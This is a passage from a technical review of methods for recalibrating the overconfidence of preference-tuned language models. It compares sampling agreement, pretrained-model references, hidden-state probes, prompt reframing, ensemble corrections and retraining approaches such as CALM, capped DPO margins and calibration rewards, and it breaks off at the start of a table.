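A recalibration map gives two answers with the same confidence the same corrected confidence, so it is of little use for a model that is almost always near certain. Some researchers therefore look for a better signal than the tuned model's own probability, and a developer can then recalibrate that signal in the usual way. They have tried agreement among repeated answers, the pretrained model's probabilities, the tuned model's hidden states, and a different way of asking the model for its confidence.

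A lower ECE alone does not make a new signal better, because fitting a curve to the old signal could have lowered its ECE too. The new signal should also separate right answers from wrong ones better, or save the developer from labeling answers. A fair comparison uses the old confidence after recalibration, but researchers often use only the raw confidence.

### Repeated answers grouped by meaning

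When an answer has several wordings, Nakkiran and colleagues add up their probabilities. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of an answer $z$, and the model writes $z$ in response to question $x$ with probability $\pi(z\mid x)$, then the probability of the meaning $k$ is

$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{z:\,B(z)=k}\pi(z\mid x).$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's semantic confidence, and a model is semantically calibrated when this confidence is calibrated. Nobody can list every wording, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum from 50 sampled answers, grouped by meaning. With 50 samples, an estimate of 0.7 has a sampling error of about 0.06.

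Their theory predicts semantic calibration only if the model can predict its own answers before generating them. They tested this by training small LoRA adapters on pretrained models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers directly from a school mathematics question. Models whose adapters did worse tended to be worse calibrated. This check needs no marked answers, so a developer could run it before deciding whether to rely on samples.

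Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often far fewer than all of the samples gave that answer. A forecaster would call this overdispersion, the opposite of the usual fault in weather ensembles.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the semantic calibration of three versions of Mistral-7B. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated. Sampling therefore does not avoid the miscalibration caused by preference tuning. If tuning puts nearly all the probability on one answer, nearly all the samples will give that answer.

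*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement among repeated answers matches accuracy in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question, 265,000 in all. On hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1's average agreement was 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48 percent of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had an average agreement of 0.82, an accuracy of 52 percent and an ECE of 0.30. For both models, the ECE equals average agreement minus accuracy, as it would if the model were overconfident at every level of agreement. So agreement needs recalibration too, at least in these models. An exploratory check on three Claude models showed similar overconfidence in the strongest one.

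Sampling also takes a lot of compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reduces this by fitting an isotonic regression that predicts whether two answers agree from a confidence score that takes less compute. After that, a single answer is enough to estimate how often the model's answers would agree. But if the answers agree more often than they are correct, this estimate will be overconfident as a measure of accuracy.

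### The pretrained model as a reference

A developer who has the pretrained model can use it to fit a temperature without any labels. Ordinary temperature scaling minimises the logarithmic score of the right answers. If nobody has marked the answers, the pretrained model's probabilities $p^0_k$ for the options can take their place. The developer then chooses the temperature $T$ that minimises the average of

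$$-\sum_k p^0_k\,\log q_k(T),$$

where $q_k(T)$ are the tuned model's probabilities after scaling.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that matching a tuned model's confidence to the pretrained model's overcorrects and makes the tuned model underconfident. This happens on questions where the two models choose different answers, because the pretrained model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answer, and the tuned model's answer is usually better. Suppose the models disagree on 20 percent of the questions, and on those the pretrained model is right 30 percent of the time and the tuned model 60 percent. If the tuned model matched the pretrained model's confidence exactly, it would be underconfident by 30 percentage points on those questions, giving an ECE of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

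Disagreements between the tuned and pretrained models also distort the fit. Suppose a question has two options, and the tuned model prefers A while the pretrained model gives A a probability of 0.4. No temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for A below 0.5, so raising the temperature always improves the fit on this question.

Disagreement-aware alignment leaves these questions out of the fit. Luo and colleagues tested it on MMLU with a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. The average ECE fell from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.164 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B. Temperature scaling with labels did slightly worse, at 0.097 and 0.087, probably because each subject had few labelled questions. The reference model can come from another developer. With the pretrained Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

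Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, object that leaving out questions on which the pretrained and tuned models disagree wastes data and ignores what happens inside the model. They converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models agreed, their probabilities were similar at every layer. When they disagreed, the probabilities diverged abruptly at an intermediate layer.

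Their method, Dual-Align, still fits a single temperature, but to all the questions. On questions where the layers diverge little, it mainly matches the two models' final probabilities. Where they diverge sharply, it gives more weight to matching how the chosen option's logit is distributed over the later layers. To compare these distributions, it computes the entropy $-\sum_l w_l\log w_l$ for each model, where $w_l=e^{v_l}/\sum_j e^{v_j}$ and $v_l$ is the option's logit at layer $l$.

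| ECE on MMLU | Raw | Disagreement-aware alignment | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align comes close to the labelled fit in all three cases, but its explanation for this success is less convincing. The paper interprets low entropy as a sign that the tuned model settles on an answer early and then keeps a uniform level of confidence, but by this formula equal logits in every layer would give the highest possible entropy. The entropy may work simply because it is another measure of how large the logits have become.

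Both methods reduce the need for labels, but they still take the confidence from the tuned model's logits, and a single temperature hardly changes which answers rank above others. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the tuned model's answer to the pretrained model and uses the average probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence. A version that needs less computation trains a small projection from the tuned model's last hidden states to those of the pretrained model, then calculates the confidence with the pretrained model's output layer. Across five data sets and three model families, BaseCal's ECE was on average 42.9 percent lower than that of the best other method without labels. The more recent *SupportCal* (2026) fits a single temperature again, but uses pretrained models to weight the samples.

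### Hidden states

A model's hidden states may contain information about correctness that its stated confidence leaves out. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these states whether an answer is right, without changing the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an eight-billion-parameter forecasting model that uses news articles to answer questions about future events. They also tested two general models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on the same kind of question. The forecasting model's developers built it from Qwen3-8B with a form of reinforcement learning on checked answers, so it is not a clean case of preference tuning.

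| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For the forecasting model, the probe halved the ECE but separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated confidence did. A recalibration map on the stated confidence might have done just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

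The GLM results are better evidence for hidden states, because AUROC rose as well. Part of the rise may be an artefact, since the reasoning text that the probes read sometimes revealed the answer or the stated probability. When Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and the smaller advantage could be due to chance. Each GLM probe needed 11,835 marked answers for training, while Platt scaling can work with a few dozen.

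On competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did compare the probe with recalibrated confidence, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidences. The probe's AUROC was 0.929, against 0.865 for the best other signal, but isotonic regression on the stated confidence gave a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). A developer could therefore do best by ranking answers with the probe and then recalibrating its scores.

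### Presenting the answer as the user's

The easiest change is to ask for confidence differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave tuned models a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They placed the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

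On MMLU, moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.098 on average when the confidence was the probability of the word "true". The reduction was 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for verbal ratings such as "high". For GPT-5.2, the reductions ranged from 0.077 to 0.113. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on MMLU questions without answer options.

The reframed confidence is still poor. For percentages, the six tuned models had an average ECE of 0.61 in the usual layout, compared with 0.39 for their pretrained versions. Reframing closed most of that gap but left a large error. When the models rated each of the four options in turn, their confidences should have added up to 100 percent. Depending on how they were asked, the totals ranged from 198 to 315 percent in the assistant's turn and from 135 to 243 percent in the user's message.

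Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so reframing may only lower confidence overall, which Platt scaling could also do. But a user can try reframing without labels or access to the model's internals.

### An ensemble correction for answers

For language models, a simple counterpart of ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) would be a logistic regression on the agreement among samples. What follows is an illustration, not a tested method. Let $s$ be the share of samples that give the most common answer. From a set of marked questions, the developer fits

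$$q=\sigma(a+b\,s),$$

where $q$ is the corrected probability that the most common answer is right. Suppose the fit gives $a=-2$ and $b=3$. An answer that appears in all 20 samples then gets a confidence of 0.73, one that appears in 14 gets 0.52, and one that appears in 10 gets 0.38.

The slope $b$ corresponds to EMOS's coefficient $d$, which sets how strongly the forecast responds to the spread. If agreement doesn't predict correctness, the fit sets $b$ to zero and assigns every answer the base rate. The intercept $a$ is like the constant $c$, because it can account for uncertainty missing from the samples, even when they all agree.

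The regression could include the logit of the token probability as a second input, so that two answers with the same token probability could receive different corrections.

A weak relation between spread and error need not rule out such a correction. In Ding's data, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for GPT-4.1 mini. EMOS was useful for the Washington ensemble even though that ensemble's spread was also only weakly related to its errors.

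### Where samples differ from weather forecasts

The members of a weather ensemble differ for physical reasons, such as their starting conditions. Samples from a language model share the same prompt and weights, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that they therefore share any systematic mistake, which averaging does not remove. In a small audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for six of 17 errors, all three further samples supported the wrong answer.

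Some AI weather models create their ensembles in much the same way. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a regional model whose members differ only in the random noise used to generate them. Their spread is on average about 0.6 times the actual error, when the ratio should be close to 1. The developers plan to vary the starting conditions as well. The counterpart for a language model might be rephrasing the question or changing the documents that accompany it.

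How much samples disagree also depends on the sampling temperature. When Sarfati and colleagues raised their forecasting model's temperature from 0.2 to about 1.6, average agreement fell from 66 to 30 percent, while accuracy stayed near 37 percent. A correction fitted at one temperature would therefore give wrong confidences at another.

Asking several language models the same question is like running a weather ensemble whose members use different versions of the physics, but different language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds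 that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Bayesian model averaging might do better than a vote because it gives redundant members less weight, but it cannot make up for a lack of independent evidence.

Weather variables are also mostly numbers, while answers are usually categories. EMOS can move a forecast from 20 to 19 °C, but no answer lies between "Lyon" and "Paris". A corrected forecast can also cover a temperature that no member predicted, as it did at Packwood. A correction for sampled answers can lower the confidence in all of them, but it cannot identify a correct answer that is missing from the samples.

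EMOS corrects both the centre and the spread of a temperature forecast. If the only outcome is whether an answer is right, the probability $p$ fixes the variance at $p(1-p)$, so there is only one quantity to correct. Without a second input, the illustrative regression is therefore little more than Platt scaling applied to agreement.

### The nearest tests

No published study appears to have applied EMOS or Bayesian model averaging to repeated answers from a preference-tuned model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) comes close to the illustration. It represents confidence as a distribution, which can come from differences in meaning among answers, and fits a logistic regression to the distribution's mean. This worked better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or histogram binning. But it leaves the distribution's concentration unchanged, whereas EMOS uses the spread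 to correct the forecast.

The closest test of an ensemble correction comes from forecasting future events, where each run gives a probability instead of a category. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model ten times per question, with web searches, and averages the probabilities. Its developers then compared several ways to correct the average. The fitted versions in the table were all tested on questions not used to fit them.

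| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Average, corrected with a straight line | 0.1119 |
| Average, corrected with isotonic regression | 0.1097 |
| Average, Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Average, Platt scaling with fitted parameters | 0.1071 |

The straight line, the simplest form of model output statistics, helped least. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by about 6 percent, more than averaging the ten runs did. Its slope of √3, or about 1.73, on the log-odds moves a forecast of 0.7 out to 0.81. But this corrected averages that were too close to 0.5, which is the opposite of the fault that preference tuning causes. Averaging had a similar effect on Kirkwood and colleagues' road temperature forecasts.

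The same fixed slope does not always help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), it worsened the Brier score of another language model ensemble from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Weather services avoid this risk by fitting their corrections to past forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) does the same for event forecasts, fitting a shared slope and intercept and a separate offset for each of nine question sources.

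All of these event corrections use only the central forecast, not how much the runs disagree. A direct test of the meteorological idea would be to fit Platt scaling to a tuned model's confidence, with and without the agreement among its samples as a second input, and compare the Brier scores on new questions.

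## The view that the model must be retrained

Recalibration maps and alternative signals leave the tuned model unchanged. Researchers who favor retraining argue that these methods don't address the cause of the miscalibration. Post-training changed the model's parameters and shifted its confidence by different amounts on different inputs, so an external correction works for some questions but not others. For example, the model that Khan and Misri recalibrated needed a temperature of 4.2 on one group of questions and 0.75 on another. Retraining might also raise the confidence of right answers relative to wrong ones, which no map from old confidences to new ones can do.

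Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, add that temperature scaling comes from a time when each classifier did one job. A language model answers every kind of question, and perhaps no single temperature suits them all. But they suspect that a single temperature would work for a slightly different model of about the same ability, and that training can find such a model.

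Huang and colleagues also conclude that the training objective has to change, but they use a different approach. They tested five ways of catching confident errors while Llama 3 8B was answering, such as prompting it to express doubt, prompting it to review its answer and comparing ten samples. No method that kept at least 97 percent of the right answers removed more than 8.3 percent of the confident errors. This is weaker evidence against post-processing than it looks, because all five methods try to separate wrong answers from right ones. A recalibration map doesn't need to do that. It could lower a confidence of 0.97 to 0.75 for all of these answers, which would make the confidence match their accuracy without identifying any individual error.

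### Fine-tuning on questions with known answers

In their 2025 paper on restoring calibration, Xiao and colleagues start from the finished tuned model, since developers often release nothing else. They show it multiple-choice questions and minimise

$$-\log \pi(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question with its options and $y$ the letter of the right answer. This is the logarithmic score, which developers also use to fit a temperature. The difference is that fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters instead of one number, so it can change confidence differently on different questions.

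Xiao and colleagues call the method calibration-aware fine-tuning, and the full version adds a term for calibration error. This version sorts the training questions into bins by confidence, measures the share of right answers in each bin, pulls the model's confidence towards that share, and repeats. In effect, it turns histogram binning into a training target. But the extra term made little difference for models at this stage, so the results they report under this name come from ordinary supervised training on right answers, without the term.

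They trained four preference-tuned models on 3,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science, and tested them on 2,000 others from the same sources. The last two columns of the table give the class-wise ECE, which is computed from the probabilities of all four options instead of only the highest one.

| Model | ECE, tuned | ECE, temperature | ECE, fine-tuning | Class-wise ECE, temperature | Class-wise ECE, fine-tuning |
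|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.058 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.040 | 0.071 |

Fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all four models, by 0.089 for Llama and by 0.012 to 0.022 for the others. But temperature scaling did better on every model by the class-wise measure. So even the results in favour of retraining depend on the choice of calibration measure.

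### Is there an accuracy beyond which calibration fails?

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when fine-tuning can restore calibration without a cost in accuracy. Take all the models that the current architecture and training methods can produce, keep those with an ECE of zero, and call the accuracy of the best one $a^*$. Its probabilities for the $k$ options of a question $x$ are $p^*_1(x),\dots,p^*_k(x)$. The target calibration error of another model, with probabilities $\hat p_j(x)$, is its average distance from these:

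$$\mathrm{TCE}=\mathbb E_x\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl|p^*_j(x)-\hat p_j(x)\bigr|.$$

The theory treats the right answer to each question as a random draw from $p^*$. Among the questions where a model gives option A a probability of 0.7, the share where A is right is therefore the average of $p^*_A$. The gap between that share and 0.7 cannot exceed the average distance between $p^*_A$ and 0.7, so the class-wise ECE never exceeds the TCE. Xiao and colleagues also prove that for every accuracy $a$, some model has a TCE of at most $2\,|a^*-a|$.

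This gives two regimes. If $a^*$ is 60 percent, a model with 50 percent accuracy is "calibratable", meaning it can reach an ECE of zero and keep its accuracy. A model with 70 percent accuracy is "non-calibratable", because by definition no model with accuracy above 60 percent has an ECE of zero. According to the paper, preference-tuned models are mostly in the calibratable regime, and further training for accuracy moves them out of it.

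The assumptions conflict. The proofs of the bounds on the TCE assume that the model can represent any probability distribution. Such a model could give every right answer a probability of 1, which means 100 percent accuracy and an ECE of zero, so $a^*$ would be 100 percent and no model would be non-calibratable. The threshold exists only if the network cannot represent every distribution, and Xiao and colleagues do not determine where it lies for a real transformer.

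A simpler objection is that post-processing can give a model of any accuracy an ECE of zero, without changing its answers, by replacing every confidence with the model's overall accuracy. This constant confidence is uninformative, but it meets the definition, which requires only an ECE of zero. High accuracy therefore does not rule out calibration. The regimes make more sense as a description of what this kind of training tends to produce.

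For the non-calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues train the model to predict the text of the question as well as the answer, which greatly raises accuracy. They also bring back the calibration term, with a weight $\lambda$. The calibration term alone drove the models to an ECE near zero and an accuracy of about 25 percent, the level of random guessing. Compared with no calibration term, the recommended weight of 1 lowered Vicuna's ECE from 0.122 to 0.047 but changed the ECE of the other three models by less than 0.002. A weight of 0.4 made all four worse than no term. One possible reason is that the term measures accuracy on the training questions, so as the model memorises them, the target rises above what the model can achieve on new ones.

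### Raising entropy without losing the task

CALM, the method of Jin and colleagues, starts from temperature scaling and generalises it. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary gets its own temperature $\tau_y$ and its own shift $l_y$. With $z_{\theta,y}(x)$ for the logit that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $y$, the probabilities become

$$f_{\alpha,\theta}(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\bigl(z_{\theta,y}(x)/\tau_y+l_y\bigr)}{\sum_i \exp\bigl(z_{\theta,i}(x)/\tau_i+l_i\bigr)},$$

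where $\alpha$ stands for all the temperatures and shifts together. Equal temperatures and zero shifts give back ordinary temperature scaling.

CALM then trains $\alpha$ and $\theta$ with different goals. The parameters $\theta$ should minimise the logarithmic score on labelled training questions. The temperatures and shifts should maximise the entropy $H$ of the predictions on $m$ held-out questions, which need no labels:

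$$\max_{\alpha}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr)\quad\text{with}\quad \theta(\alpha)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f_{\alpha,\theta}(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The reasoning is that tuned models are overconfident, so spreading out their probabilities moves them toward calibration, while the condition on $\theta$ preserves their performance on the task.

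Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model after every small change to $\alpha$. CALM takes a shortcut. It copies the model, trains the copy for 20 steps on the task, and uses the difference in loss between model and copy as a measure of how far the model is from its best. It then computes two gradients: $g_{\text{ent}}$, for lowering the negative entropy, and $g_q$, for closing the gap to the copy. The update to $\alpha$ and $\theta$ goes against the direction

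$$d=g_{\text{ent}}+\lambda g_q,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(\gamma-\frac{\langle g_q,g_{\text{ent}}\rangle}{\lVert g_q\rVert^2},\,0\right).$$

If a step towards higher entropy already closes the gap fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, the second term steers the step back towards the task. The constant $\gamma$, here 0.5, sets the required rate.

Maximizing entropy lowers the model's confidence but doesn't determine how far it should fall. Entropy is highest when every token has equal probability, which is extreme underconfidence, and nothing in the objective measures the share of answers that are right. The task loss doesn't obviously set a stopping point either. If $\alpha$ halves all the logits, a flexible enough network can double them and restore the original probabilities. Any gains from CALM must then come from solving the problem only approximately, and so from the learning rates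 and the number of steps. Jin and colleagues chose each model's learning rates by looking for the lowest ECE, which does require labels. The ECEs they list for the chosen settings are identical to their reported results, so they may have chosen the rates using the test questions.

### The same four models, measured again

Jin and colleagues used the same four models as the 2025 study and included its fine-tuning method in their comparison. In the test below, the training and test questions came from the same sources. The unrepaired values come from the paper's other multiple-choice test, in which the models had the same accuracy.

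| ECE | Unrepaired | Fine-tuning | CALM | Temperature | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 0.178 | 0.241 | 0.175 | 0.022 | 2.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.239 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 1.42 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.059 | 1.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.245 | 0.253 | 0.056 | 6.44 |

In the first study, models had an ECE between 0.024 and 0.065 after fine-tuning. In the CALM study, all four models had an ECE of about 0.24 after fine-tuning, which for three of them was higher than before. Unfamiliarity with the method cannot explain the difference, because four of the five people who worked on CALM also worked on the first study. The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways.

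| | 2025 study | CALM study |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Sources | MMLU, medical exams, elementary science | The same, plus harder school science |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.0001 |
| Questions per step | 2 | 16 |
| Passes over the data | 5 | 5 |
| Calibration term | None | A thousandth of the weight of the main loss |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 1 to 4 | 5 to 12 |

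The calibration term probably doesn't explain the gap, since it was absent in one study and nearly absent in the other. The learning rate is a better candidate. It was 20 times higher in the CALM study, though larger batches meant that training took about 625 steps instead of 7,500. The gains in accuracy also suggest that the CALM training changed the models more. If Llama was overconfident at every level, its average confidence after fine-tuning was about 0.96 in the CALM study, compared with at most 0.67 in the earlier one. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers became overconfident in a similar way, as training kept raising their confidence on examples they already classified correctly. This explanation remains a guess, because even the unrepaired models had quite different ECEs in the two studies, with Vicuna's at 0.142 in the first and 0.058 in the second.

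The same loss function can repair calibration or ruin it, depending on how hard and how long one trains. A developer can find the right settings only by measuring calibration on labelled questions that were not used in training, and those same questions would be enough to fit a temperature. In this test, Jin and colleagues gave the fine-tuning method a single fixed setting but chose CALM's from six, so fine-tuning could probably have done better than 0.24.

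Defenders of post-processing can cite the results for temperature scaling, which fits a single number. It had a lower ECE than CALM on all four models and took less than a minute to fit, while CALM took about two hours to train. CALM had a slightly lower class-wise ECE for Vicuna and OLMo. Label smoothing, an older technique that trains the model towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the right answer, also had a lower ECE than CALM on three models. Jin and colleagues expected temperature scaling to do better when the test questions resemble the ones used for fitting, and they designed CALM mainly for questions that do not.

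Temperature scaling also did much better here than in the 2025 study, where it left a calibration error of between 0.060 and 0.113. The fitting method may be part of the reason. Jin and colleagues minimised the logarithmic score, which varies smoothly with temperature. Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on a validation set, and ECE is noisy to minimise because it is binned.

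Neither study tested whether retraining better separates right answers from wrong ones, which is the one advantage that only retraining can have. Both measured ECE and accuracy but did not report AUROC or the resolution term of the Brier score.

### A ceiling on the preference margin

Fine-tuning and CALM try to repair a model after preference tuning. Huang and colleagues change preference tuning itself. The ordinary DPO loss always rewards a wider margin $\Delta$ between the preferred and the rejected answer, so they put a ceiling on it:

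$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\;M_{\max})\bigr),\qquad M_{\max}=M_0\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_0}{\log|V|}\right).$$

Here $H_0$ is the entropy of the starting model's first token, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main experiments. Once $\beta\Delta$ passes the ceiling, the loss is flat, so the pair stops affecting the model. The ceiling is lower when the starting model was uncertain, on the theory that training should not make a model very confident where it lacks knowledge.

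In practice the ceiling moves little. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so $\log|V|$ is about 10.4. An entropy of 0.9, typical of the tuned model, gives a ceiling of 3.5, and an entropy of 3 gives 2.8. Having a ceiling seems to matter more than adapting it. In a pilot test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the moving ceiling produced between 138 and 143.

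For the main experiment, Huang and colleagues put the ceiling in place and repeated their ten-pass DPO run on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, using 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, ceiling | ECE, DPO | ECE, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 0.354 | 0.298 |
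| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The ceiling reduced confident errors by 35 percent after eight passes and by 31 percent after ten. It reduced them by only 2 percent after a single pass, which is closer to normal practice. The largest reduction from a single pass was from 102 errors to 91, in a version of Llama 3 8B without earlier preference tuning.

Calibration stayed poor even with the ceiling. The ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes while accuracy held at about 48 percent, so the model apparently grew more confident below the 0.95 threshold even as errors above it became rarer. Another table gives an ECE of 0.357 before any DPO and 0.361 after one pass with the ceiling, which conflicts with the 0.279 here. On either set of figures, the ceiling limits further damage but does not undo what earlier training did. After one pass with it,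 15 percent of the answers at 0.95 or above were wrong, while a calibrated model would get at most 5 percent wrong. The paper compares the ceiling with ordinary DPO, not with a fitted temperature, but a model with an ECE of 0.36 would need further correction in any case.

### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on checked answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared it with supervised training on three Qwen3 models, using 500 examples per task. On common-sense questions, the models started with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.30. Supervised training lowered this to between 0.06 and 0.09, and reinforcement learning only to between 0.15 and 0.24. For the smallest model, accuracy plus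 ECE was 0.97 before reinforcement learning and 0.98 after it. If the model was overconfident throughout, this sum is its average confidence, which means its confidence barely changed and the ECE fell only because accuracy rose.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows now and then. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers per question from the original models and looked at the probability of the token that states the decision. It was above 0.99 in 95 to almost 100 percent of the answers, right or wrong. By that point the model has already reasoned its way to a decision, and the last token merely copies it out. There were practically no cautious answers to reward. Their own method therefore adjusts the probability of the decision token directly, which lowered the ECE by up to 9 percentage points. (The supervised models answered without reasoning first,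 which may account for part of their better calibration.)

A model that states its confidence in words has more room to vary it. RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues that Sarfati and colleagues describe, asks for an answer and a confidence $p$, and adds a Brier score to the reward for being right. With equal weight on both parts, the reward is

$$y-(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected reward is

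$$q-(p-q)^2-q(1-q)=q^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The best confidence is $p=q$, as with any proper score. This confidence earns an expected score of $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, reporting 60 percent confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive the best possible score. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score in the full reward, an honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct would receive 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

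Preference tuning needs a different correction, because no program checks the answers. Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores. They propose retraining the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that a high score raises the reward for a good answer and lowers it for a bad one. This removes the incentive to sound certain about everything. But "good" still means preferred by the people or systems that compared the answers, so the stated confidence can be only as accurate as their judgement.

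Rewards for accuracy and for calibration can also require conflicting changes to the same parameters. Sarfati and colleagues describe another method, DCPO, which therefore trains the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately. They used DCPO to train the version of Qwen3-8B whose stated confidence still had an ECE of 0.125 on competition mathematics after isotonic regression. Even retraining and post-processing together can therefore leave a sizeable error.

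## Whether the fine-tuned model still separates right answers from wrong ones

A fitted curve can make a tuned model's confidence useful only if right answers still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The main retraining studies did not measure this, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### The limit on recalibration

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state exactly what a recalibration map can achieve. Let $S$ be the model's confidence in an answer, and $C$ the share of right answers among all answers with that confidence. Let $Q$ be the chance that the answer is right, given everything one can observe about the question and the answer. The expected Brier score then has three parts:

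$$\text{Brier score}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,(S-C)^2}_{\text{reliability}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,(C-Q)^2}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\bigl[Q(1-Q)\bigr]}_{\text{unpredictable}}.$$

The term with $C-Q$ measures the information lost when a single number replaces everything observable. The best possible map replaces each $S$ with its $C$, which removes the reliability term and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. Their classifier always answers 0.5 when the true chances are 0.9 or 0.1. The lost information accounts for 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25, and no map can recover it.

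A strictly increasing map, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, also leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order. Isotonic regression can change AUROC by creating ties. In the earlier example with eight answers, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.75. The isotonic fit ties three pairs that were in the wrong order, which raises AUROC to 0.84. That gain comes from fitting the noise in those eight answers. On new answers, the same map could just as easily tie pairs that were in the right order, which would lower AUROC.

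The table compares the 100-answer example with a model that reports a confidence of 0.9 for all 100 answers and gets 55 right. The last column shows how many of the 45 errors a person would find by checking the 40 answers with the lowest confidence, choosing at random among ties.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier | Brier after recalibration | AUROC | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
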